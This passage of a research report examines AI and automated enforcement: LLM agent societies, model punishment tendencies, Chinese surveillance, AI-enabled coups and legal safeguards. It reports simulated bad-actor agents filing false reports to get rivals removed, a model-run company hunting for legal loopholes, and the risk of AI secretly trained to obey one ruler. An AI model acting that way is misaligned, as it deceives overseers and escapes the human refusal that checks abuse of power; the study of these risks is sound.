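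An agent is also more likely to commit a crime at some point if it makes many choices. One that chose a crime 1 per cent of the time would almost certainly look law-abiding if asked only once. Over the 72 turns of a three-day run, it would have about a 52 per cent chance of committing at least one crime, if each choice were independent.

The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to. None of the 10,000 profiles described a person whose job was to create conflict. The nine ordinary residents of the rebuilt town also committed fewer crimes when proof was more certain, but there were too few runs to rely on that finding.

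### Language models as lawmakers and judges

Very few experiments let a language model set penalties and change them as others adapt. Wang and colleagues ran one, in which a company tried to maximise its profit at the expense of three workers over four simulated months. A language model played the company and each worker, and language models wrote the laws, judged the lawsuits and decided the penalties. At set intervals, the lawmaking model reviewed the workers' cases and could then add, change or repeal rules.

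The result resembled the repeated redesign in Jin and colleagues' model. The company might cut spending on safety, for example. When the lawmaker closed that loophole or raised the fine, the company recalculated and looked for another way to exploit the workers that no law yet covered. In six runs that began without laws, the workers' average welfare score was 67.5 with a lawmaker and 58.8 without one, though the scores varied a good deal between runs. The workers therefore seem to have benefited from the lawmaker's escalation. The researchers didn't measure whether the penalties became excessive or test whether the lawmaker would relax a rule once the company obeyed it.

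The researchers also ran a corrupt version of the simulation, in which any ruling or new law that favoured the workers had a 70 per cent chance of being reversed. The workers' lawsuits fell from an average of 7 to 3.7, while the company's rose from 0.8 to 4.3. The workers turned to protest and sabotage, which the lawmaker suppressed with laws that favoured the company. The same lawmaking and judging models protected the workers or helped to exploit them, depending on the reversal probability the researchers set.

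### Do language models punish too readily?

Other experiments test a single decision to punish. In *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), an observer saw one player split 30 points with another. The observer had 10 points and could give up as many as 9 of them, depending on the round, to wipe out the first player's earnings. The researchers compared 1,017 people with 4,068 agents based on four models that are now old.

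People punished more often as the split became more unfair, and less often as punishment became more expensive. The models punished more often than people did and mostly followed a threshold. They tended not to punish an even split, but they punished a split of 16 to 14 nearly as much as one of 20 to 10. Cost also affected their decisions less. *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025) used a similar game and also found high rates of punishment in several models.

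Both people and models were more likely to punish when asked to rate their feelings before deciding, and the effect was larger for three of the four models than for people. An agency that used such a model could therefore change how often it punished by adding a question that seems unrelated to policy. But Liu and colleagues fixed the size of the penalty, so their results don't show how severe a sentence the models would choose.

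Newer models also tend to predict more punishment than people do. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, asked 871 people how observers would react to everyday breaches of social norms, such as taking credit for a colleague's work. People expected the observer to do nothing in 60 per cent of their answers about strangers, but in only 22 per cent of those about close friends and relatives. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, predicted more gossip and confrontation than people did. When asked what observers should do, rather than what they would do, the models moved from gossip towards open confrontation, while people still preferred restraint.

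Some of the models did expect more inaction from strangers, so they partly captured the pattern. Predicting a reaction is also different from deciding a case, and a model that expects bystanders to object might still dismiss a minor charge if instructed to be lenient. The results give an agency reason to test such a model on cases that experienced officials would let pass, because an accuracy test made up only of clear violations wouldn't reveal the problem.

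### False reports and a milder remedy

An AI enforcer that relies on reports also has to deal with false ones. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated agents that competed to market products, answer users' questions or catch fish. In each setting, agents could report rivals for breaking the rules. Half the agents were bad actors, which the researchers had either told to win at all costs or trained on bad advice and insecure code.

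When a single report was enough to remove an agent, the trained bad actors in the marketing and question-answering simulations got good agents removed nearly as fast as bad ones, though their training had not covered reporting. In the fishing simulation, their reports were mostly accurate, probably because overfishing by others reduced their own catch.

Having a small language model check each report improved the results in all 12 combinations of simulation and bad actor. Removing any agent whose report the checker rejected worked best against agents explicitly instructed to abuse the system. But good agents sometimes make mistakes, and in one combination this rule did worse than removing agents at random.

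A milder rule proved more reliable. It gives each agent a credibility score,

*ρ* = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*)),

where *v* is the number of its reports that the checker has confirmed, *f* is the number it has rejected and *k* sets the cost of a rejection. Reports from agents with low scores count for less, and the checker looks at a case only when the reports about an agent add up to at least 0.67, the score of a newcomer. With *k* = 3, one rejected report lowers a newcomer's score to 0.33. An agent with five confirmed and five rejected reports falls to 0.13. If each rejection counted only as much as a confirmation, the same agent would keep a score of 0.54 and could go on mixing true reports with false ones.

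This rule ranked first or second among five methods in 11 of the 12 combinations. The penalty for lying escalates, but a false accuser only loses influence and stays in the simulation. Ye and Steinhardt designed the escalation, and the language model only judged whether each report was true.

Rules that increase penalties step by step have had little testing. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) specified such a scale for agents that maintain a shared body of knowledge, but no agent reached the first penalty in 500 rounds, because the system had already reduced the influence of those that misbehaved. The supervisor in the coded-language simulations never changed its rules. There is some evidence that language models punish readily in a single case, but hardly any about whether they would keep raising penalties or relent over months of enforcement.

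### What the simulations say about people

How an artificial society behaves depends heavily on the rules its designers choose, even rules that look like minor details. In *Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026), four simulated buyers and four simulated sellers traded under five sets of market rules, while the value of the goods to each trader stayed the same. The agents achieved 88.6 per cent of the possible gains from trade when everyone submitted a sealed price and a computer matched the offers, but 56.4 per cent when random pairs each made one offer.

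The market rules also changed which model looked capable. Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 100 per cent with sealed prices but 35 per cent in an auction where agents arrived one at a time and could accept or post an offer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 81 per cent in that auction but 33 per cent in paired bargaining. Someone who had tested only one set of rules might have mistaken its effect for a trait of the agents. Market rules affect human traders too, and a computer handles much of the trading when it matches sealed offers. Chupilkin warns against treating the figures as stable measures of how people, or language models in general, behave in markets.

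The same thing happened in the rebuilt town, where agents had to stand in a particular place to report a crime. This requirement was copied from the original simulation, and changing the place raised reporting eightfold when proof was certain. A researcher who stopped after the second study might have concluded that better proof has no effect.

The choice of model matters at least as much. In the original towns, the number of crimes ranged from 0 to 683 depending on the model, and the experiment doesn't show which town most resembles a human one. A town of ten Grok agents also has less variety than a town of ten people. Rai and colleagues found that the models' answers clustered more tightly than people's, so a simulated public would probably include too few members who don't care about a violation. If its members also expect too much punishment, tolerance will look rarer in the simulation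 than it is among people.

These experiments therefore can't predict how many drivers a new fine would deter. They apply more directly to AI agents that trade or negotiate for companies, because an operator can block an agent's action in software just as the researchers did. A legislature could also use agents to search a draft law for loopholes, as the simulated company did. A lawyer can check whether each loophole is real without assuming that the agents behave like people, but estimating how many people would use it requires evidence from people.

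## Can automated enforcement move a state towards authoritarian rule?

Authoritarian drift is a gradual change in which legal and political limits on a government's enforcement powers weaken and officials use those powers against the opposition. Automated enforcement could contribute by reducing the number of people a ruler depends on, by showing the police whom to arrest, or by making people afraid to speak. Governments can also repurpose systems they bought to fight ordinary crime or built for an emergency. Most of the evidence comes from China, which was a one-party state long before it had facial recognition. This evidence can show whether automation makes an autocracy more repressive, but not whether automation can turn a democracy into an autocracy.

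### The red health codes in Zhengzhou

In April 2022 four rural banks in the Chinese province of Henan froze their customers' savings, and depositors began travelling to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to protest. At the time, people in China needed a green code on a phone app to enter most public places. A red code was meant only for people with COVID-19 and their close contacts. In June, healthy depositors found that their codes had turned red, some as they scanned in at Zhengzhou's main railway station, according to *Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app* (Chang and Luo, 2022).

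City investigators counted 1,317 depositors with red codes. Only 446 were in Zhengzhou, and the others had scanned the city's code from home. Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* reports that two epidemic-control officials decided to assign the red codes and ordered three others to carry out the decision, including the head of the city's "stability maintenance" department and an employee of the city's data bureau.

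So five officials had restricted about 260 people each, many of them in other provinces. Stopping the same people in person would have required police at stations across the country, any of whom might have objected or talked to a journalist. Nobody has reported that any of the five officials refused.

The scheme failed within days because the press covered it, and the codes turned green again. The city removed one of the two officials from his post and demoted the other, Zhang Linlin. Three weeks later, nine depositors said their codes had turned red again, although they hadn't left their home cities. One woman's code changed back within minutes of her calling Zhengzhou's hotline. The data bureau blamed a system upgrade, according to Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022).

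The codes did not stop depositors from gathering outside the central bank's Zhengzhou branch on 10 July. News agencies put the crowd in the hundreds, while the political scientist Patricia Thornton writes of several thousand. Police forced protesters onto buses, and men in plain clothes beat them. In a concession the next day, regulators said they would start repaying customers with deposits of up to 50,000 yuan ($7,442), as Hong Kong Free Press' *China banks to repay some customers after mass protests* (2022) reports.

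By August 2024 Zhang was party chief of the city's culture and tourism bureau, a post at her old rank. Party rules bar promotion for up to two years after a warning like hers, according to Bloomberg's *China's Promotion of Disgraced Covid Official Sparks Backlash* (2024), so she returned soon after the bar ended. Caixin Global's *Career Rehabilitation of Punished Chinese Officials Raises Eyebrows* (2024) lists her among several officials whose careers recovered after a scandal. Only if the press finds out can an official who receives a similar order expect a career setback, and it would last about two years.

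### Arrests in place of welfare

Surveillance may also lead a government to spend less on the people it isn't arresting. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt*, argues that dictators usually can't tell committed opponents from people with milder complaints, because both have reason to hide their views. A dictator can still keep the milder critics from protesting by spending on welfare and other things that benefit everyone. Committed opponents are too expensive to win over, but they struggle to mount a large protest alone. If surveillance identifies them, arresting them becomes cheaper than paying for benefits for everyone.

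Suppose a county has 100,000 residents, 100 of whom would organise a protest. Giving every resident an extra 50 yuan in welfare costs 5 million yuan, and each arrest costs 20,000. If the police know who the organisers are, they can arrest all of them for 2 million yuan. If only one arrest in ten catches an organiser, they need 1,000 arrests, which cost 20 million yuan and anger 900 other families. Arrests cost less than welfare once more than 40 per cent of them catch an organiser.

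Xu tested the theory on China's Golden Shield Project, which gave police population databases and internet monitoring, and later street cameras. About 40 prefectures (units below a province) finished the first phase by 2005, and 280 finished later. Between 2008 and 2012, 660 counties and city districts piloted the cameras in three waves. Xu compared how spending and arrests changed in places with and without the completed systems.

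| Outcome | System | Estimated effect per county |
|---|---|---|
| Public security spending | Databases | 4 to 12 per cent higher |
| Welfare spending | Databases | About 31 million yuan lower |
| Agriculture spending | Databases | About 10 million yuan lower |
| Education spending | Databases | No clear effect |
| Political prisoners | Cameras | About 0.1 more a year, against an average of 0.13 |
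| Hospital beds | Cameras | 2.4 per cent fewer |

Welfare spending didn't fall in absolute terms, but it grew more slowly where the databases were complete. The spending results are less secure than the evidence on prisoners, because they cover only two years after 2005 and the prefectures that finished their databases early may have been the keenest on policing. For prisoners, arrests in the last wave of camera pilots had followed almost the same path as in other counties until the cameras arrived. The extra arrests come to about 63 a year across all 660 pilots. That is few for a country of China's size, but the arrests may frighten many more people.

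By 2017 the difference in arrests had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that people may have learned to hide from the system. These explanations have very different implications for how long surveillance stays effective, but the data don't show which is correct.

Better information doesn't always make repression more selective. In Xinjiang, where China interned Muslim minorities on a huge scale, leaked documents show that a police data platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps. Xu's theory concerns stable dictatorships that want to avoid mass repression, but the government had already chosen mass repression in Xinjiang.

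### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence that AI helps an autocracy suppress protest comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). *AI-tocracy* combines data on 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, taken from a global database based on news reports, with records of almost three million Chinese government contracts. In 28,023 of these contracts, police and other security agencies bought from companies that make facial-recognition software.

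Security agencies bought more of it after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (about 18 episodes in a quarter), purchases in the next quarter rose by 0.2 standard deviations, or roughly 0.7 contracts, compared with an average of 1.7.

Fast growth or some other change could have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore made a second estimate using only the differences in unrest that they could predict from the weather. When people were protesting elsewhere in China, a local thunderstorm or poor visibility affected whether there were protests locally too. The police had no reason to buy software because of a thunderstorm, so any purchases that followed were probably a response to the unrest. This estimate was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

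The researchers tested whether the software worked by comparing how much unrest the same kind of weather produced in places with different amounts of the software. Where past purchases of it were one standard deviation higher, the weather's effect was about a quarter weaker. When agencies had also bought high-resolution cameras, the researchers put the reduction at half, although the coefficients they report imply 60 to 70 per cent. Cameras without the software made no difference. Nor did facial recognition used by bodies such as hospitals, schools and public banks, which suggests that the effect wasn't simply due to a modern, well-run local government.

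The estimate of a quarter is only weakly significant in the simplest analysis, but it becomes more significant when the researchers account for population. Agencies also chose how much software to buy, so places that bought more may have differed in other ways, such as having more informers. Past unrest and police hiring didn't explain the result. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

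The study also supports the idea that rulers need fewer people. Police departments that had bought facial recognition hired significantly fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. But Deng, Demes and Chen, in *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, describe a system that merges digital technology with grassroots organisations, so it still needs people to visit homes.

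Government contracts also helped the suppliers. Within two years of a first contract that followed unrest, a firm had produced about 49 per cent more software products, including commercial ones. Such firms also became three times as likely to start exporting, so other governments can buy tools developed partly with Chinese police money.

### New uses for old systems

The Zhengzhou officials used a public health system against protesters. Moscow's authorities did something similar with cameras they had promoted as a way to fight crime. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the metro with a cardboard figure of a well-known protester. Police found him within days, apparently using facial recognition, and a court fined him. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated his rights, but by then Russia had left the Council of Europe and no longer accepted the court's rulings.

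Democracies have also used data for purposes other than the one it was collected for. Singapore, a semi-democracy, promised to use its COVID-19 contact-tracing data only to trace contacts, then admitted in January 2021 that the police could obtain it for criminal investigations. Parliament then limited police use of the data to serious crimes. In the German city of Mainz, police investigating a man's death obtained the details of 21 restaurant guests from a contact-tracing app, although the law forbade it, and prosecutors later apologised. Neither case involved an attack on political opponents, and both governments had to answer public criticism.

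Emergency systems don't always outlast the emergency. Sri Lanka intends to keep its fuel codes after the crisis that brought them back, but China took its national travel-tracking app offline in December 2022 and stopped most health code checks. Even so, a government can quickly rebuild a system it has shut down, since it still has the engineers and the experience.

### Who keeps quiet, and who resists?

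Surveillance can discourage political activity without any arrests. In an experiment, Xu (2022) found that digital surveillance and human informers both deterred political participation. A national survey and a natural experiment based on the 2015 chemical explosion in Tianjin supported the result. Xu argues that digital surveillance meets little resistance because it is unintrusive. Most people rarely notice a database, whereas an informer can be a neighbour who betrays a confidence.

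The effect may weaken as people get used to being watched. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance*, argue that monitoring makes Chinese citizens more obedient in everyday matters, partly because they also watch one another. As they get used to monitoring, they reassess how risky it is to disobey. The fish vendors in Chile learned in much the same way, although they had far less to fear from a mistake.

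People also object to some kinds of surveillance more than others. *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) reports two survey experiments with over 2,000 Chinese internet users. Everyone read about the benefits of digital surveillance, and some also read that the state used it to monitor the population or repress particular people. The participants then rated four increasingly intrusive measures, starting with cameras in public areas. They weighed the risks of surveillance against its benefits, and when the risks were more salient they rejected some measures rather than surveillance as a whole. People who support cameras for catching thieves therefore may not support other ways the police might use them.

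Heavy surveillance can make it easier to punish protesters, but it doesn't always help a government prevent protest. In November 2022, after a deadly fire in the city of Urumqi, people in many Chinese cities demonstrated against the COVID-19 controls, often holding blank sheets of paper. Police later used phone data to track down some of the protesters. The government abandoned most of the controls within weeks, though the virus was already spreading too fast to contain.

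### When soldiers and officials refuse

A ruler can't personally arrest thousands of people. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that anyone who wanted to seize power has until now needed many others to cooperate, and that this has been a check because those people could refuse. If AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, and was loyal to one leader, a small group could take power without that cooperation. They are mainly concerned with AI far more capable than a speed camera, but the red codes are a small-scale example of machines replacing people in this way.

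The argument assumes that refusal has restrained leaders. South Korea is the best recent example of this. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. WBHM's *South Korea's president removed from office over ill-fated declaration of martial law* reports testimony from senior officers that he ordered them to drag lawmakers out, which Yoon denied. Enough lawmakers got in to vote the decree down. The Constitutional Court later said that parliament had been able to act quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their duties passively.

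Unlike the reluctant soldiers, police chief Cho Ji-ho sent hundreds of officers to the parliament and tried to keep lawmakers out, and the Constitutional Court removed him in December 2025, according to Associated Press' *South Korea's Constitutional Court removes police chief over martial law involvement* (2025). The soldiers' reluctance gave parliament and the court time, but those institutions still had to act. In April 2025 the court upheld all five grounds for removing Yoon without any dissent on the merits, according to I-CONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*.

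Refusal achieved much less in Myanmar. More than 3,000 soldiers have deserted since the coup of February 2021, according to DIIS's *Soldiers in Myanmar defect after the coup*, yet the military was still governing in 2026. In Iran, few soldiers refused orders during the protests of December 2025 and January 2026. Good Authority's *Why Iran's conscript army didn't side with protesters* (2026) explains that the government relied less on its conscript army than on the Revolutionary Guards and their Basij militia, which it vets for loyalty.

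Research described by Good Authority, covering more than 36,000 days of protest worldwide from 1997 to 2015, found that conscript armies responding to protests used violence as often as volunteer ones, even though conscripts might seem less willing to shoot at people like themselves. *Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, 2025) also describes the evidence that peaceful protest encourages soldiers to defect as "limited and mixed".

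Such studies may miss quieter forms of refusal. IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, describes how Latin American armies have stayed in their barracks or avoided clashes with civilians when presidents ordered them to use force. The soldiers in Seoul also seem mostly to have acted slowly rather than openly mutinied. Software carries out commands without deliberate delay, so automation could remove this kind of restraint even where open mutiny is rare.

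Automating only some enforcement jobs might be enough to move a state towards authoritarian rule. Research by Gallopin, described in the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *In Practice*, finds that a soldier's decision to defect depends on what he expects other soldiers to do. Suppose each of 100 officers will refuse an order only if at least half of the force refuses too. If the government replaces 60 of them with machines that always obey, no more than 40 can refuse, so none of the remaining officers will, even though they are no more loyal than before.

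On the other hand, when a few technicians control a system, each of them has more power to stop it. The employee of Zhengzhou's data bureau might have been able to block all 1,317 red codes, while a policeman at a station could have let through only a few travellers. A ruler would therefore choose those technicians carefully. Developers can also train AI systems to refuse illegal orders, but somebody could secretly train them to obey one person, so it is uncertain whether the systems would obey the ruler.

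People's refusal to follow orders probably matters most in democracies. An established dictator has usually spent years promoting loyal officers, so machines would add less to his power. An elected president who wants to stay in office illegally has to rely on soldiers and officials who serve the state and expect to answer to a court. If AI could replace them, the president would gain a loyal force like the one Iran's rulers already have. South Korea's President Yoon had no such AI when he declared martial law in 2024, and existing tools such as China's red health codes can't physically remove lawmakers from parliament.

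### Democracies with the same tools

Britain has a network of plate readers, and South Korea traced COVID-19 patients through card payments, phone locations and street cameras, but neither has become a dictatorship. When South Korea's president tried to rule by decree, he used soldiers, and the country's extensive surveillance didn't keep him in power. In the United States, Edward Snowden's leaks about mass surveillance in 2013 led Congress to limit the collection of phone records two years later. Xu contrasts this retreat with the steady growth of digital surveillance in dictatorships, where governments pay less attention to courts and public opinion.

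People can censor themselves even in democracies. Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped abruptly after Edward Snowden's revelations about government surveillance. The readers were doing nothing illegal, and the government hadn't threatened them.

Recent American events are more worrying. In November 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that more than 50 agencies had run searches connected with protests on Flock's network of plate readers. In January 2026 a federal agent in Maine told a woman who was filming him that she was going into a database and was now considered a domestic terrorist. The Department of Homeland Security denied having such a database. The Flock searches show that officials can use plate readers against lawful protest, but a search is less serious than an arrest, and some searches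 may have concerned violence at a demonstration. Journalists and campaigners could also obtain and publish the search records, and cities could cancel their contracts.

Weak democracies may be at greater risk. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023) found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI, particularly in years of domestic unrest. These imports coincided with a decline in the quality of their institutions. The surveillance may have contributed to the decline, or governments already attacking their institutions may have wanted better surveillance.

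In Hungary, political change came before the new enforcement powers. Viktor Orbán's government had spent over a decade weakening independent courts and media before parliament passed a law in March 2025 that let police ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Participants risked a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500). The police banned the Budapest march in June, but at least 100,000 people came, far more than in earlier years. In July the police announced that they would not take action against participants.

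## Which safeguards limit abuse of automated enforcement?

Most people accused through automated enforcement lack the crowd support that the Pride marchers in Budapest had. They depend on laws that forbid some uses of the technology, people who check the results, and limits on what authorities may record and earn. Some developers and lawyers also want AI systems to refuse certain orders.

### Bans on particular uses

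The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law whose first prohibitions took effect in February 2025, bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions. The ban protects people who would stay away from a demonstration if they thought cameras could identify them. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies only if a system identifies people at a distance without their involvement, works in real time, covers a place open to the public and is used for law enforcement. A shop that scans faces on its own behalf to catch thieves falls under other rules.

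National law may allow three exceptions. Police may search for missing people and specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, try to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or look for a suspect in a listed crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance, although in an emergency police can start without approval and request it within 24 hours. Two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

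Attending a banned march is punishable by a fine, far below the threshold of four years in prison, so Hungarian police couldn't lawfully have used live recognition to find the Pride marchers. But they could have photographed the crowd and searched for the faces later without breaking the AI Act's ban, which covers only real-time use. As Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains, the Act treats searches of recorded images separately. It classes them as "high-risk", so police may carry them out if they meet certain duties.

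An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed those duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for many uses, including some in law enforcement, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The two-person check is one of the high-risk rules, so police may be able to use live recognition for more than a year before the check becomes mandatory, unless national law already requires it. Italy has switched on real-time facial recognition in the meantime, according to McConvey's *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk* (1 October 2026).

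The Act also bans software that predicts whether an individual will commit a crime, but only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The ban generally doesn't cover predictions about places, so patrol software like PredPol would probably be legal. A list like the one in Pasco County, which drew on criminal records, would lead to a dispute over whether it relied "solely" on profiling or personality traits.

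A ban also needs somebody to enforce it. The Act prohibits building face databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet. Köver (2026), in *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* ("A ban that nobody enforces"), reports that the face search engine PimEyes has carried on, while the responsible German regulator says little. Residents can more easily check whether a city has ended a plate-reader contract, because they can see whether the cameras are still up.

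### Court review

Courts can stop a system that the legislature approved. The Dutch government's System Risk Indication, or SyRI, combined records from many agencies and flagged people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Its risk model was secret, and the law didn't require officials to tell people they had been flagged. Campaigners sued in 2018, and in February 2020 The Hague District Court ruled that the legislation violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*).

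The Dutch court accepted that fraud detection met a "pressing social need", according to OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*, and it did not object to using software for this. It then asked whether the law behind SyRI struck a fair balance between that need and people's privacy. The law failed this test mainly because SyRI was too opaque, it collected too much data, and the purposes of the collection were too vague, according to IAPP's *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*. There was no sign that SyRI used deep learning, but the law would have allowed it, and the court had no way to check what the model did.

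The government didn't appeal, and Privacy First, one of the groups that campaigned against SyRI, says several cities had already stopped using it in 2019 because of the lawsuit. This is strong evidence that court review can end a system. But the 2014 legislation had been in force for about six years when the court ruled. A government that loses because its law was too vague can also write a more detailed one. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a new law on sharing data between agencies, which critics called "Super SyRI".

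Regulators can also limit abuse. Austrian police photographed a man at a climate protest in Vienna in March 2023 and compared his face with more than 600,000 others in a database. The match led to a criminal investigation, which the authorities later dropped. He learned about the search only because he used his legal right to see his data. epicenter.works' *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition*, an account by the group that brought his complaint, reports that the regulator found the search unlawful. The police had relied on a provision written for fingerprint records. They pointed to their internal precautions, but the regulator agreed with the complaint that safeguards have to be in the law, where the police can't change them.

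By then the police had been using the technology since 2020. People could not challenge searches they didn't know about, so the right to be told about a search is as important as the right to sue over it.

### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. Such decisions are allowed if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. A law that authorises such decisions must include its own suitable safeguards.

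The obvious way to get around Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts "solely" automated decisions, is to have an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, when it ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit-rating agency that calculated scores for banks. It held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a fraud score that officials nearly always follow could count as an automated decision, even if an official signs the letter.

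An Amsterdam appeals court had reached a similar conclusion that April in a case closer to enforcement. Uber's software had flagged drivers for suspected fraud, and the company had deactivated their accounts. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic. In February 2025, in a case about the company Dun & Bradstreet, the Court of Justice ruled that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how an automated decision used their data, and that publishing a formula isn't enough.

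The GDPR doesn't govern police work, which falls under a separate EU directive with similar but weaker rules. A right to contest a decision also corrects only one case at a time. Robodebt, for example, continued for years after tribunals began ruling against its method. Appeals would protect more people if authorities had to suspend the penalty during the appeal and apply each ruling to everyone whose case used the same calculation.

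### How well do people check machines?

Most of these rules assume that a human reviewer will notice when the machine is wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses two experiments that cast doubt on this. In the older one, Linda Skitka and colleagues (1999) had people monitor instruments in a flight simulation and gave some participants a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, its users missed the problem 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for people without an aid. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, its users followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though their instruments contradicted it.

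Green and Chen (2019) asked participants to assess criminal defendants before trial, with or without a risk score. Participants anchored on the score, and in some conditions it widened the racial gap in their assessments. Reviewers may also miss the errors that most need correcting. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites research by Sele and Chugunova in which people were less likely to correct the least accurate recommendations than the better ones.

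These results may exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this tendency to defer, known as automation bias, and four that didn't. Five of the nine had recruited people online to do tasks in which they had no stake. The four that found no bias all tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs, and when such experts did show the bias, it was much weaker. The police officer in Modesto who rejected about a fifth of red-light photographs was evidently checking them rather than deferring to the cameras.

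Experts still need enough time to review each case. The benefits agency in the earlier example flagged 29,300 people, two-thirds of them wrongly. If a proper review takes half an hour, the agency needs 14,650 hours, or about nine full-time reviewers. If it employs two, they have six and a half minutes for each file, which might be enough to read the flag but not to phone an employer. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

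A rule that requires only "human involvement" lets an authority avoid finding out whether its reviewers catch the machine's errors. The authority could test them by secretly mixing in cases that it knows the machine got wrong. Airports do something like this when they project images of fake weapons onto baggage screens. If reviewers approve most of the planted errors, the authority should give them more time or send them fewer flagged cases.

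### Limits on records, and dates when powers end

Limits on how long data is kept guard against the misuse of old records for new purposes. New Hampshire requires police to delete a number-plate reading within three minutes unless the plate is on a list of wanted vehicles. Flock's network normally keeps readings for 30 days, so it holds roughly 20 billion at any time, compared with about 1.4 million if it followed New Hampshire's rule. Police would still get an alert when a stolen car passed, because the comparison takes seconds. But they couldn't look up who had parked near a clinic or a protest last week, or where a murder suspect had driven.

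Deletion also keeps records from a worse government that might later take office. Its main weakness is that it achieves little if another agency receives the data within the three minutes, so a limit on retention needs a limit on sharing too. Illinois had restricted sharing by law, but federal border officers could still see its plate data. Governments can also buy similar information from companies that police rules don't cover.

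An expiry date ends a temporary power unless the legislature renews it. France allowed police to test AI for detecting abandoned bags and unusual crowd movements in video from large events, including the 2024 Paris Olympics. The test had to end in March 2025. An official evaluation found that the software performed unevenly, but Parliament voted to extend the test to 2027. The Constitutional Council struck down the extension because legislators had attached it to an unrelated bill on transport security. The government then tried again in a bill on the 2030 Winter Olympics.

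The French deadline led to an evaluation and a vote that an open-ended power might never have had. Expiry dates occasionally end a power. The American provision once used to collect phone records in bulk lapsed in March 2020 after Congress, which had renewed it several times, failed to agree on another extension. An expiry date offers little protection if the legislature always renews the power, and an emergency makes renewal easier.

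### Registers and audits

A public register lists the automated systems an authority uses, so that journalists and the people affected know what to ask about. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened registers in 2020. Registers fail when authorities don't fill them in. Britain made entries compulsory for central government departments in early 2024, but the *Guardian* reported that November that no department had registered a system since. EU police have to register high-risk systems, but in a section of the EU database that the public can't read.

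Auditors with access to a system and its data can learn more than a register shows. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms that government bodies used, and only three met its basic requirements. The police's crime-prediction system was among the six that failed.

An audit helps only if somebody acts on it, so an auditor who can order a system to stop is more useful than one who can only publish findings. Amsterdam tried hard to build a fair model for selecting welfare applications to investigate, but abandoned it after a 2023 pilot. The model was biased against different groups from the ones its designers had worried about, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. British police chiefs, by contrast, reversed a stricter facial recognition setting that was meant to reduce racial bias.

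### Removing the profit and lowering the fine

Fines become a source of abuse when the enforcer keeps the money. The economists Thomas Garrett and Gary Wagner found in 2009 that North Carolina counties issued more traffic tickets in the year after their revenue fell, but didn't issue fewer after it rose. Police wrote those tickets, but a camera operator can change the number of fines much more easily by adjusting a threshold.

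North Carolina provides a rough test of taking the profit out of camera fines. In 2006 an appeals court ruled that at least 90 per cent of the money from red-light camera fines in the city of High Point belonged to the public schools. High Point and several other cities soon ended their camera programmes. But the ruling also left too little to pay for the cameras, so the closures don't prove that the cities had wanted only the money. A better arrangement would send fines to a general fund and pay for the cameras from a fixed budget. California bars cities from paying camera suppliers by the ticket, which addresses the supplier's incentive to issue more tickets but not the city's.

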